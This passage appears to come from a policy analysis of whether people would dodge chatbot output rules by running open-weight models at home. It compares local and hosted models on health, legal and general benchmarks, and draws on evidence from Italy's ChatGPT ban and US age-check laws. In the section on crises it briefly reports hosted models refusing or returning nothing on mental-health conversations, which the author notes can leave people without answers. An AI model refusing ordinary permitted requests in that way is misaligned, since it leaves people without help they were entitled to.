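The main estimate of how far models on home hardware lag behind the best models of any kind is from August 2025. It is still the newest estimate for consumer cards listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI first worked out the largest model that would fit on Nvidia's best gaming card at 4 bits per parameter. The limit was 28 billion parameters when that card was the RTX 4090, and 40 billion once the RTX 5090 came out. Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the top scores over time of open-weight models under that limit, and another to those of the best models of any kind. The lag is the average distance between the two lines in months.

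The lag was just over seven months on two sets of difficult exam questions and about six months on an index that combines many tests. It was longest, at 12.4 months, on LM Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That pattern supports the analysis's warning that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag may be longer in real use than on the exams.

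A year behind may sound worse than it is. In Epoch AI's data, the highest-rated small model on LM Arena had 1,382 points and GPT-5, the best hosted model, had 1,461. On the scale that such ratings use, a gap of 79 points means that voters would choose the small model's answer in about

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(79/400)) ≈ 39%

of comparisons. GPT-5 was clearly better, but a user who saw only one answer would often have had no reason to complain.

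Later results suggest that the lag has not grown much. According to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), by April 2026 Qwen3.5 27B had matched the medium setting of GPT-5, which was then eight months old, on a general index of ability. It had not matched GPT-5's strongest setting. In August a newer version, Qwen3.8 27B, scored 52 on the index, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna, a hosted model that OpenAI had released in July. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called it "truly astonishing" and noted that it was only one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

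Artificial Analysis has since made its index harder, so the same model's lower score of 20 now does not mean that it got worse. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* describes the model as notably slow and wordy. Even on commercial servers, it takes nearly half an hour to complete an average task in the index because it reasons at such length. With reasoning switched off, its score halves. The tasks are much longer than a question about eviction, but a home user who wants the advertised quality will have to leave reasoning on and wait for the answer.

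In mid-2026 the engineer Osman predicted in *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and considered this conservative. By August such a model had nearly matched GLM-5.2 on the old index, but it may still be weaker at something a particular user needs, because an index can hide such a weakness.

Smaller models are catching up too. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, a ranking from late 2026, K2 Horizon, a model with 7 billion parameters, scores 263. Gemma 4 31B, which was among the best small models in April, scores 254. K2 Horizon's weights take up 3.5 GB at 4 bits, so an ordinary laptop can now run a model that scores slightly higher in this ranking than one of the spring's best models for a gaming card.

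Estimates that cover open-weight models of all sizes are less relevant to the tenant, though people often quote them. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that a US government centre that tests AI instead found that the gap with American models was widening. Both results are mainly about models that need a data centre.

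### Everyday questions

Rules about advice concern everyday questions from ordinary people, and a model can answer these adequately even if it is well behind on hard science problems. Saad-Falcon and colleagues put about a million questions to more than 20 models that can run locally. Half were real messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, and nearly all the rest were reasoning problems. Each question was asked without a follow-up.

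In the headline result, local models can handle 88.7% of the questions, but only if someone knows in advance which of the 20 or more models will do best on each question and picks that one. A person at home usually runs one model. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, handled 71.3% and needs a workstation. Qwen3 14B averaged 60% across the four sets of questions, and Qwen3 8B, which suits a laptop, averaged 57.5%.

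On the real ChatGPT messages, the best local model did much better, succeeding on 88.9% of them. But for these messages, Saad-Falcon and colleagues counted an answer as a success if another AI model judged it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. Qwen3-235B was a strong model in 2025, but matching it does not show that an answer was correct, or that it was as good as what ChatGPT would say today.

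The trend is probably more reliable than any single figure, because each year's models were judged by the same standard. The best local model of 2023 handled 23.2% of the questions, the best of 2024 handled 48.7%, and the best of 2025 handled 71.3%. The revised version of the paper adds tests of multi-step tasks, which show a similar pattern, but the main figures still only cover models up to October 2025. Small models have improved a lot since then, so the 2026 share is presumably higher.

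### Health and mental-health tests

Health is the best-studied kind of advice. OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on 5,000 invented health conversations. For each one, physicians listed what a good reply should do and what mistakes it should avoid. The model writes the next reply, and a second model grades it against the list.

OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6% at its highest reasoning effort. A few months earlier, the company's hosted GPT-4.1 had scored 48% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 52%. So a model that fits on a workstation beat two leading hosted models of the same year, although stronger hosted models already existed.

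HealthBench scores are comparable only when the same model did the grading. *MeditronFO* (2026) graded gpt-oss-120b with two models other than the one OpenAI had used. One gave it about 7 points more than OpenAI's grader had, and the other about 16 points more. On the hardest questions, the more lenient grader more than doubled the score. A small model can therefore look better than it is if its developer uses a lenient grader and compares the result with a rival's published score.

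*MedPsy* (2026) presents two medical models small enough to run on a phone, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. All the models tested were scored by the same three graders, and under each grader both MedPsy models beat MedGemma-27B, a much larger medical model from Google. The 4-billion version led on every aspect of the test, including when to send someone to emergency care. This suggests that specialised training can make up for a large difference in size. However, MedGemma is also an open-weight model, so the comparison does not show how MedPsy performs against ChatGPT.

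*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations that clinicians judged relevant to mental health. Qwen3 8B, the only one that clearly suits a laptop, did as well as Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap hosted model from Anthropic, but much worse than the best hosted models. Qwen3 8B came out in the spring of 2025, so the comparison probably understates what a laptop can do now. But general progress in AI may not carry over to mental health conversations, since Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 all scored below earlier models from the same companies.

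Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, gave models 207 published case reports and asked them to choose the right diagnosis from a list. They also asked multiple-choice questions on eye disease, some about diagnosis and some about treatment.

| Test | Models for home computers | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, all 5,000 conversations | gpt-oss-120b 57.6% | GPT-4.1 48%; Gemini 2.5 Pro 52% |
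| HealthBench-Psych | Qwen3 8B 44.6% | Claude Haiku 4.5 44.1%; GPT-5.5 62.4% |
| HealthBench-Psych, 119 hardest conversations | Qwen3 8B 17.7% | Claude Haiku 4.5 18.1%; GPT-5.5 40.4% |
| Diagnosis, 207 case reports | Gemma 4 31B 86.5%; gpt-oss-20b 80.7%; Qwen3.5 9B 76.3% | GPT-5.1 89.4%; Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.8% |
| Treatment of eye disease, 91 questions | Gemma 4 31B 69.2%; gpt-oss-20b 60.4%; Qwen3.5 9B 64.8% | GPT-5.1 72.5%; Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.5% |

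On diagnosis, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.1 differed by no more than the margin of error for 207 cases. Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, was more clearly behind. Every model, including the hosted ones, did worse on treatment than on diagnosis, and a person at home usually wants to know both what she has and what to do about it.

The user's language can matter more than the size of her computer. In one set of medical questions from *HealMed* (2026), Qwen3-32B scored 4.14 in English, slightly above the hosted GPT-5.4 at 4.04. It scored lower than GPT-5.4 in Spanish (3.95 against 4.24), Chinese (3.96 against 4.50) and Zulu (1.94 against 4.19). A New Yorker who asks in Spanish gets slightly worse answers from a private model than from a hosted one, but a speaker of a language with less text online may get far worse answers.

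### Eviction law

There is no equivalent of HealthBench for testing home models on legal advice. Nobody appears to have published a test comparing how well home models and a hosted model answer tenants' questions. Artificial Analysis publishes a legal index, but it uses the same five tests as the company's finance index, and these mostly cover office work, reading documents and general knowledge.

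The limited indirect evidence suggests that these models are weak on facts. Artificial Analysis runs a knowledge test that takes off points for wrong answers but not for admitting ignorance. GPT-5 scored −10 in the April comparison. Qwen3.5 27B, which matched it on the general index, scored −42, and Gemma 4 31B scored −45. A larger model in the Qwen3.5 family did better, at −30. Artificial Analysis attributes the gap to size, and says that small models cannot close it by reasoning for longer. This makes sense, because a model with fewer weights has less room to store facts, and reasoning cannot recover a fact the model has not stored, such as how many days' notice New York requires.

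The tenant can supply the facts herself. Suppose that a private model recalls the right rule 60% of the time and, when it has the rule, applies it correctly 95% of the time. It then gives a sound answer in

0.60 × 0.95 = 57%

of cases. A hosted model that recalls the rule 90% of the time and applies it correctly 97% of the time is right in about 87%. If the tenant pastes in the statute, the private model rises to 95% and the hosted one to 97%, so a gap of 30 points shrinks to two. These rates are invented, but small models do seem much closer to large ones in reasoning than in knowledge.

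This works only if she finds the right statute. A hosted service will often search the web for it. A private model can do the same with the right software, but she would have to reconnect her computer to the internet, and the search company would see her searches. Even hosted legal tools that retrieve real documents make mistakes.

### Tests and real users

All these results come from tests in which someone other than the user wrote the question. The case reports that Munim and colleagues used already contained the findings from the patient's scans, and the right diagnosis was on the list. Someone at home who types that her stomach hurts may not mention the detail that matters for the diagnosis.

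In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave about 1,300 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some could consult GPT-4o or one of two open-weight models, Llama 3 and Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted them named one in only about a third, no better than those without a model. Users left out important information and did not always pick the right suggestion from the model's reply.

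The two open-weight models in the trial are too big to run on a gaming graphics card, and all three models tested are now old. No similar trial seems to exist for the models that people run at home in 2026. If something other than the model's skill limits the result, a difference of a few points in test scores may matter little to the tenant. A hosted service with the right follow-up questions might help her more than one with better legal knowledge.

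### In a crisis

Nobody appears to have directly compared how private and hosted models respond to people in a crisis. Only 19 of the 610 conversations in HealthBench-Psych are mainly about suicide or self-harm, so it does not provide that comparison. Flathers and colleagues also warn against treating its scores as evidence that any model is safe for crisis response.

The text of the reply may not differ much between models. MedPsy's results on emergency referral show that a small model can learn when to tell someone to seek help. Refusals are a poor measure of how well a model gives advice, because refusing can also leave a person without an answer. Claude Opus 5 returned nothing in 10 of the 610 conversations, several of them about psychiatric medication, and Claude Fable 5 returned nothing in three. None of the other models, including Qwen3 8B, refused.

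Private models probably differ from hosted services mainly in lacking their filters, logs and human reviewers. Hosted services have also failed people badly, if the allegations in the lawsuits against OpenAI are true. For someone who is suicidal or psychotic, a private model is probably still more dangerous, even when its individual replies are just as good.

### A fixed level of skill

Much of the debate about open-weight models is about how far they are behind. For advice this may be the wrong thing to measure. Explaining an eviction notice takes a certain amount of skill, and the amount does not rise when OpenAI releases a better model. If hosted models reach that level at time *t* and private models lag by *L*, private models reach it at

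*t* + *L*

and stay above it, however far ahead the hosted ones go. Suppose that GPT-5 was the first model good enough to advise the tenant, in August 2025. With a lag of 12 months, a gaming card could do it by August 2026. A permanent lag would have protected the rule for only a year.

Computer security is different because attackers and defenders are in a race, so a six-month lead can be useful every year. The tenant isn't in a race with her landlord, because the law requires him to get a court order even if he uses a better model than hers.

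Qwen3 8B scored two and a half times as high on HealthBench-Psych as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, when people were already telling it about their depression. If GPT-3.5 Turbo was good enough to concern a legislature, so is Qwen3 8B, which runs on a laptop.

Harder questions require a better model, and the evidence on these is less favourable to models run on private computers. On the 119 hardest mental-health conversations, Qwen3 8B earned less than half of GPT-5.5's score, and even GPT-5.5 missed most of the points. People's expectations can also rise, so a tenant used to good answers from ChatGPT might stop trusting a model that would have impressed her two years earlier.

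People also start to believe models at a lower level of ability than they should. Small models write fluently long before they are accurate about the law, and the knowledge test suggests that they often guess when they should answer "I don't know". An output rule meant to protect people from bad advice therefore matters most for models between those two levels. A tenant who avoids the rule by using a private model comes to little harm if that model is reliably right about evictions.

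## How many people would move to private models

People who dislike what a restricted chatbot will say can now run a model at home that is good enough for many of the same questions. Whether this makes an output rule pointless depends on how many people would switch because of the rule, which nobody has measured. There are rough figures for how many people run private models today, and some good studies of what people did when a government or a company cut them off from something else online.

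### How many people run them now

More than a billion people use AI, apparently almost all of them through hosted services. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. Pew's question listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples, and the polling company Verasight reports that their makers account for the vast majority of use.

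Polls like these do not count private models. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a survey of 2,015 American adults in October, began by defining "AI service" as consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A poll of that size would have trouble detecting switching in a single state even if it asked about private models. If 1% of adults ran one, the sample would include about 20 of them, and perhaps one would live in New York.

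Software makers report larger numbers. Ollama is a popular program that downloads an open-weight model and runs it with a single command. In July 2026 its makers said 8.9 million developers used it each month, twice as many as in January, according to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*. That is just under 1% of a billion.

The true share of people with private models could be higher, because Ollama has competitors. But many of the 8.9 million probably use it at work, since the company also says its program is in use at 85% of the Fortune 500. Some may use only Ollama's cloud service, which runs models too big for a customer's own machine, so they still have a provider. Ollama also calls its users developers, and the tenant with an eviction notice probably isn't a developer.

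Counts of installs and downloads are worse guides. Ollama reports close to a million installs a week. If each install were a new and lasting user, Ollama would have gained 4.5 million users in about a month, but that gain took half a year. One person may install it on several machines, and many people presumably try it only once. Monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b are an equally poor guide to home use because few homes have a computer that can run it.

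Other large figures are about open-weight models in general. Peter Fenton, an investor who sits on Ollama's board, predicts that such models will generate a "supermajority of tokens" within two years. In a May 2026 survey by SlashData and Mozilla of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models. Both could be right even if nobody switched to a private model, because companies also run open-weight models in hosted services.

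A reasonable guess is that fewer than one AI user in a hundred talks to a private model about personal matters. That number could grow quickly, as the number of Ollama users has. But most of today's users chose private models without any output rule to escape, so their number doesn't measure how many more people would switch because of one.

### What attracts people and what puts them off

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) is the best account of these users' motives. It covers r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own hardware. The researchers collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and closely read 134 that had drawn a lot of comments.

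Many members wanted control because companies had changed hosted models without notice and broken things members had built on them. Others wanted privacy, including one who used models in therapy and had to keep patients' information on the premises. Some liked to experiment without a bill. One member had processed 8 billion tokens at home for $20 of electricity, when the cheapest hosted service would have charged $400.

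Dislike of safeguards was the motive most relevant to output rules. Members called the filters on hosted services "paternalistic" and used altered models for horror stories and erotic role-play. So some people do leave hosted services because of what those services refuse to say, and a law that required more refusals would presumably give people more reason to leave. None of the examples, though, involves someone who wanted legal or medical advice and could not get it.

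Members also complained that the software for private models was scattered and hard to install, and one called it "a usability nightmare". They found the models worse than hosted ones in general ability and in languages other than English. One member calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it cost less than paying OpenAI. The data cover only people interested enough to join the forum, so they leave out anyone who gave up earlier or never heard of private models.

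Installation has become easier since then. Hunt (2026), in *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, describes getting a model running on a Windows laptop in about five minutes. A writer for a computing website is not a typical novice, but the step that some forum members could not complete in 2024 is now fairly simple. The remaining obstacles are needing a suitable computer, getting slower answers, and not knowing that the option exists.

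Some members of the forum held a version of the strong conclusion. They suspected that companies publish weights partly to make legislation harder, since "enforcement becomes pointless" once the models are out. Lee and colleagues report this remark alongside complaints about SB 1047, the vetoed California bill on developers, so it seems to have been about rules on models, not rules on what ChatGPT may tell a tenant. The remark is fair about recalling weights but, like the rest of the argument, it doesn't show how many people would avoid output rules by moving to private models. People who already run their own models are unaffected by such rules, but they are poorly placed to judge how many others would join them.

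### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used the sudden ban as an experiment, comparing 1,786 Italian users of GitHub, the code-sharing site, with 6,407 in Austria and France.

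On an ordinary day, about 2.4% of the programmers who listed an employer or other organisation released a new version of their software. In the first two working days of the ban, the Italian rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, relative to the other two countries. Over the next three working days there was no clear difference. The result is rather fragile, because the programmers' total activity did not fall and those who listed no organisation were unaffected.

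Italians could get around the ban on ChatGPT with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another place. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches for VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected without it. Over the week they averaged 21 points higher. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by nearly 10%.

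According to *Beyond Code* (2025), searches for VPNs returned to their old level once the ChatGPT ban ended, so people may have wanted VPNs only to reach ChatGPT. Some programmers may have switched tools instead, since *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a hosted coding assistant, remained available throughout the ban. Neither study had data on how many individuals used a VPN.

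Italy shows that people who depend on a chatbot will quickly restore their access if it takes only a few minutes. It is much weaker evidence about moving to private models, which were poor and hard to install in April 2023. The programmers were also more skilled than most users and had lost the whole service. Under an output rule on legal advice, the tenant could still use her chatbot to write emails, so she would have less reason to look for another.

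### Age checks on pornography sites

The best evidence about evasion comes from age checks on pornography sites. Since 2023, laws in 25 US states have required these sites to verify that visitors are at least 18. Pornhub, the largest, blocked everyone, including adults, in nearly all of those states. Its main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) studied the browsing of about 550,000 American adults who had agreed to let a research company track them. The company knew which market each device was in, so a VPN could not hide a visitor's state from the researchers. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had just closed with devices in states where it was still open, from 16 weeks before each closure to 8 weeks after.

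Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 biggest adult sites before the restrictions:

- about 50 were on sites that ignored the law and stayed open;
- 30 continued on sites that had restricted access, apparently through VPNs;
- 10 moved to the sites that ignored the law;
- 10 stopped.

The VPN figure is an inference, because the data did not show directly who used one, but other evidence fits the general picture. In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) found that Google searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51% three months after the laws passed. Searches for a large site that ignored the law rose by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. Brown and colleagues found a 54% fall in time spent on Pornhub. These percentages cannot be added up, since each is relative to a different starting level.

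The laws therefore cut the time that adults spent on these sites by only about a tenth. Passing an output rule does not ensure that it works. But the people who evaded the laws were still using hosted websites. In the earlier formula *c* × (1 − *s*), almost all the leakage came from a lower *c*, the share of people from whom hosted services withheld what they wanted, rather than from a higher switching share *s*.

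The same could happen with chatbots. If ChatGPT stopped giving eviction advice in New York but not in New Jersey, the tenant could turn on a VPN and ask again. She would get an answer from a better model than her laptop can run.

| Way around an output rule | What it takes | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| VPN or false age | A few minutes | The same hosted model |
| Hosted service that ignores the rule | A new account | Another hosted model, perhaps a worse one |
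| Private model | A good enough computer, a download of several gigabytes, some patience | Usually a weaker model, with no company involved |

People have little reason to take the last route while the first two are open. If Congress passed a national rule, or OpenAI applied New York's rule everywhere, an American VPN user would have to find a foreign service that ignored the rule. Some people who would have used a VPN might then install a private model, so better enforcement against hosted services would raise *c* and probably *s*.

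Brown and colleagues tracked more than 200,000 smaller adult sites and found no meaningful move towards them. Almost everyone who changed sites went to XVideos or XNXX, which were already famous. If chatbot users behave the same way, most of those who leave ChatGPT will switch to another chatbot they have heard of rather than download a model from Hugging Face.

The study may overstate how readily people would switch, because one pornography site is a close substitute for another, whereas a laptop model may be noticeably worse than ChatGPT. But it may also understate switching, because it followed people for only two months after each closure, and habits can take longer than that to change. It also did not record anything people did in private browsing windows.

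Danaher and colleagues, whose 2020 study Brown and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern when British orders required internet companies to block sites offering pirated films and television. When the companies blocked one dominant site in 2012, its users moved to other pirate sites. When they blocked 53 sites together in 2014, people pirated less and used legal services more. Pirates could still find what they wanted after 2014, but many evidently stopped looking. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because former pirates could subscribe to a cheap streaming service, while the tenant can't get a lawyer's help as cheaply.

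### After therapy bans and Character.AI's age limit

Nobody seems to have published a study that followed users after a state banned AI therapy. Such a study might find that few of them moved to private models, because Illinois residents who lost the therapy app Ash can still use ChatGPT.

In Pew Research Center's February survey, one in ten American adults, or roughly 27 million people, said they used chatbots for emotional support. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) cites evidence that almost half of people with mental-health conditions have turned to a chatbot for psychological support. If a strict national rule cut off all 27 million from this support and 5% of them switched, private models would gain about 1.35 million users. That would greatly increase the number of people who run private models, but the other 95% would either go without the forbidden answers or get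 them from a hosted service.

Character.AI ended open-ended conversations for under-18s on 25 November 2025, but there is no good study of where those users went. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) points out that it was easy to sign up with a false age, so many teenagers may have got round the restriction and stayed on the platform.

Stricter age checks could push some people toward private models. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes a user who gave up a companion app when it asked to verify their face, because they feared being hacked or identified. It is unclear whether they then moved to a private model, but someone with these fears has a particular reason to want one, since it requires no identity check. Others in the study defended the apps as a source of comfort and creativity, and some had come to depend on them to cope.

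Many teenagers could manage a simple workaround. *Four in five UK 16- and 17-year-olds have seen online pornography* (City, University of London, 2021) reports that 46% of those surveyed had used a VPN or Tor. The American pornography data cover only adults, and the indirect clues about minors conflict. People aged 18 to 24 stopped less often than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But households with children cut back more than other households, perhaps because minors on the family computer gave up more easily.

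### When switching would cancel the benefit

Whether a rule does good overall depends on how many of its targets switch to private models, how much harm those people suffer, and how much worse private models are for them. A rule could do good overall even if half of its targets switched, or do harm even if only a few did.

Take all the harm of some kind that people suffer from hosted chatbots before a rule, such as harm from bad mental-health advice. Let *h* be the share that falls on those who will switch. Let *e* be the fraction by which the rule cuts harm among those who stay. Finally, let *k* be the harm that private models do to the switchers, as a multiple of what they suffered before. After the rule, the remaining harm, as a fraction of the original, is

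(1 − *h*)(1 − *e*) + *hk*.

Subtracting this from 1 gives

net reduction = (1 − *h*)*e* − *h*(*k* − 1).

The first term is the benefit to the people who stay, and the second is the extra harm to those who leave. The figures below are illustrative.

| Cut in harm among those who stay (*e*) | Share of harm on switchers (*h*) | How much worse private models are (*k*) | Net effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
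| 80% | 5% | 1.5 times | Falls by about 74% |
| 80% | 50% | 1.5 times | Falls by 15% |
| 80% | 50% | 2 times | Rises by 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 1.5 times | Falls by 7% |

The rule increases harm when *h* is greater than *e* ÷ (*e* + *k* − 1). If private models are one and a half times as harmful (*k* = 1.5), *h* would have to exceed about 62% under an effective rule (*e* = 80%), but only about 17% under a weak one (*e* = 10%). A rule that most people can dodge with a VPN is therefore more likely to do net harm than a strict one, because the damage to the few who switch can more easily outweigh its small benefit.

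If private models are no more harmful than hosted ones, *k* is 1, and switching can reduce the limits' benefit but can't turn it into a loss. That value may be about right for a tenant who pastes the statute into a good 2026 model. *k* is probably above 1 for a suicidal person, who loses a hosted service's filters and human reviewers by switching, though nobody has a reliable estimate.

The formula counts only the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. It leaves out the harm to people who would have received good advice and now receive none. For medical and legal questions, this omission could matter more than switching to private models.

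### Who would switch

The share of harm that falls on switchers can be very different from the share of users who switch. Suppose that 5% of users switch. If they suffer as much harm on average as everyone else, *h* is also 5%. If they each suffer five times as much,

*h* = (0.05 × 5) ÷ (0.05 × 5 + 0.95) ≈ 21%,

and the net reduction in the first row of the table drops from 74% to 53%. For *h* to reach 50%, the switchers would have to suffer 19 times as much as other users.

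The people best able to switch are programmers and hobbyists like those on r/LocalLLaMA. They know that models invent things, and many would check an answer before acting on it. If they make up most of the people who switch, *h* may well be smaller than 5%, and the rule would be only slightly less effective for not reaching them.

The tenant would probably not switch, because even a simple installation is a lot of trouble for one urgent question. She would more likely search the web, ask a friend or try another chatbot. A person who talks to a companion every evening has much more to gain from an hour of setting up. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* mentions reports of teenagers who spent as long as seven hours a day on Character.AI. But companion users also have a reason to stay, because a favourite character and its memory of past conversations are on the company's servers.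 They can describe the character to a private model, though the copy may not feel the same.

People in a crisis are the hardest to predict. Severe depression can make even small tasks exhausting, so people who have it may be unlikely to install new software. But a man who believes that companies are spying on him has a strong reason to prefer a model that works offline, and nobody will notice if it agrees with his delusions. A few such users could account for much of the harm. They are the main reason to doubt that a mental-health rule will succeed just because few people switch.

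The problem is worse for sexual images of children because the people most determined to make them are also the most likely to switch to private models. A rule on hosted image services may still stop some impulsive users, but a state needs criminal law to deal with the rest.

### Assistants that come with the phone

So far, people have had to choose to run a private model. Apple and Google already put small models on some of their phones for tasks such as summarising text. A future phone might come with a full conversational assistant that works offline, so its owner could use a private model without installing anything or even knowing where it was running.

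This would make offline AI much more common, but output rules might still reach it. A phone maker that supplies an assistant is a provider in the ordinary sense, because it offers an AI service to other people, even though the model runs on the buyer's own chip. Like the seller of an app with a model inside it, the phone maker would probably come under laws on anyone who "provides" a chatbot. It would also have the money to pay a fine, and would usually control the system instructions and filters, which the owner of a locked phone cannot easily change.

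Such an assistant might even reduce switching, because someone who wants privacy or a chatbot that works on a plane could get either without looking for an open-weight model. A regulator would mainly lose the logs.

General-purpose apps are harder to classify. Lee and colleagues mention PocketPal, an app that runs open-weight models on a phone. Its developer supplies the program, but the user can choose the model and how to use it. Treating the developer as the provider of all of a model's output would be rather like holding a web browser's maker responsible for every website. The case for treating the developer as a provider would be much stronger if the app came with a therapist character.

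Websites may turn out to be the bigger problem. According to HTTP Archive's *Generative AI*, groups at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, are working on two designs. In one, the browser comes with a model. In the other, called "Bring Your Own AI", a website sends a model to the visitor's device and runs it there. Downloading the model takes a lot of bandwidth, but the visitor needs no technical skill.

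The owner of a site like this would still be a provider, but could be a volunteer abroad who ignores New York's letters, as XVideos and XNXX ignored the age-check laws. The conversations could stay on the visitor's device, so even seizing the site's server might reveal nothing about them. Using the site would take little more effort than turning on a VPN. The pornography study would then be a much better guide to how people would respond than it is now. In that study, people kept up about four-fifths of the time they had spent on the sites that complied, either there or on a site that did not comply.
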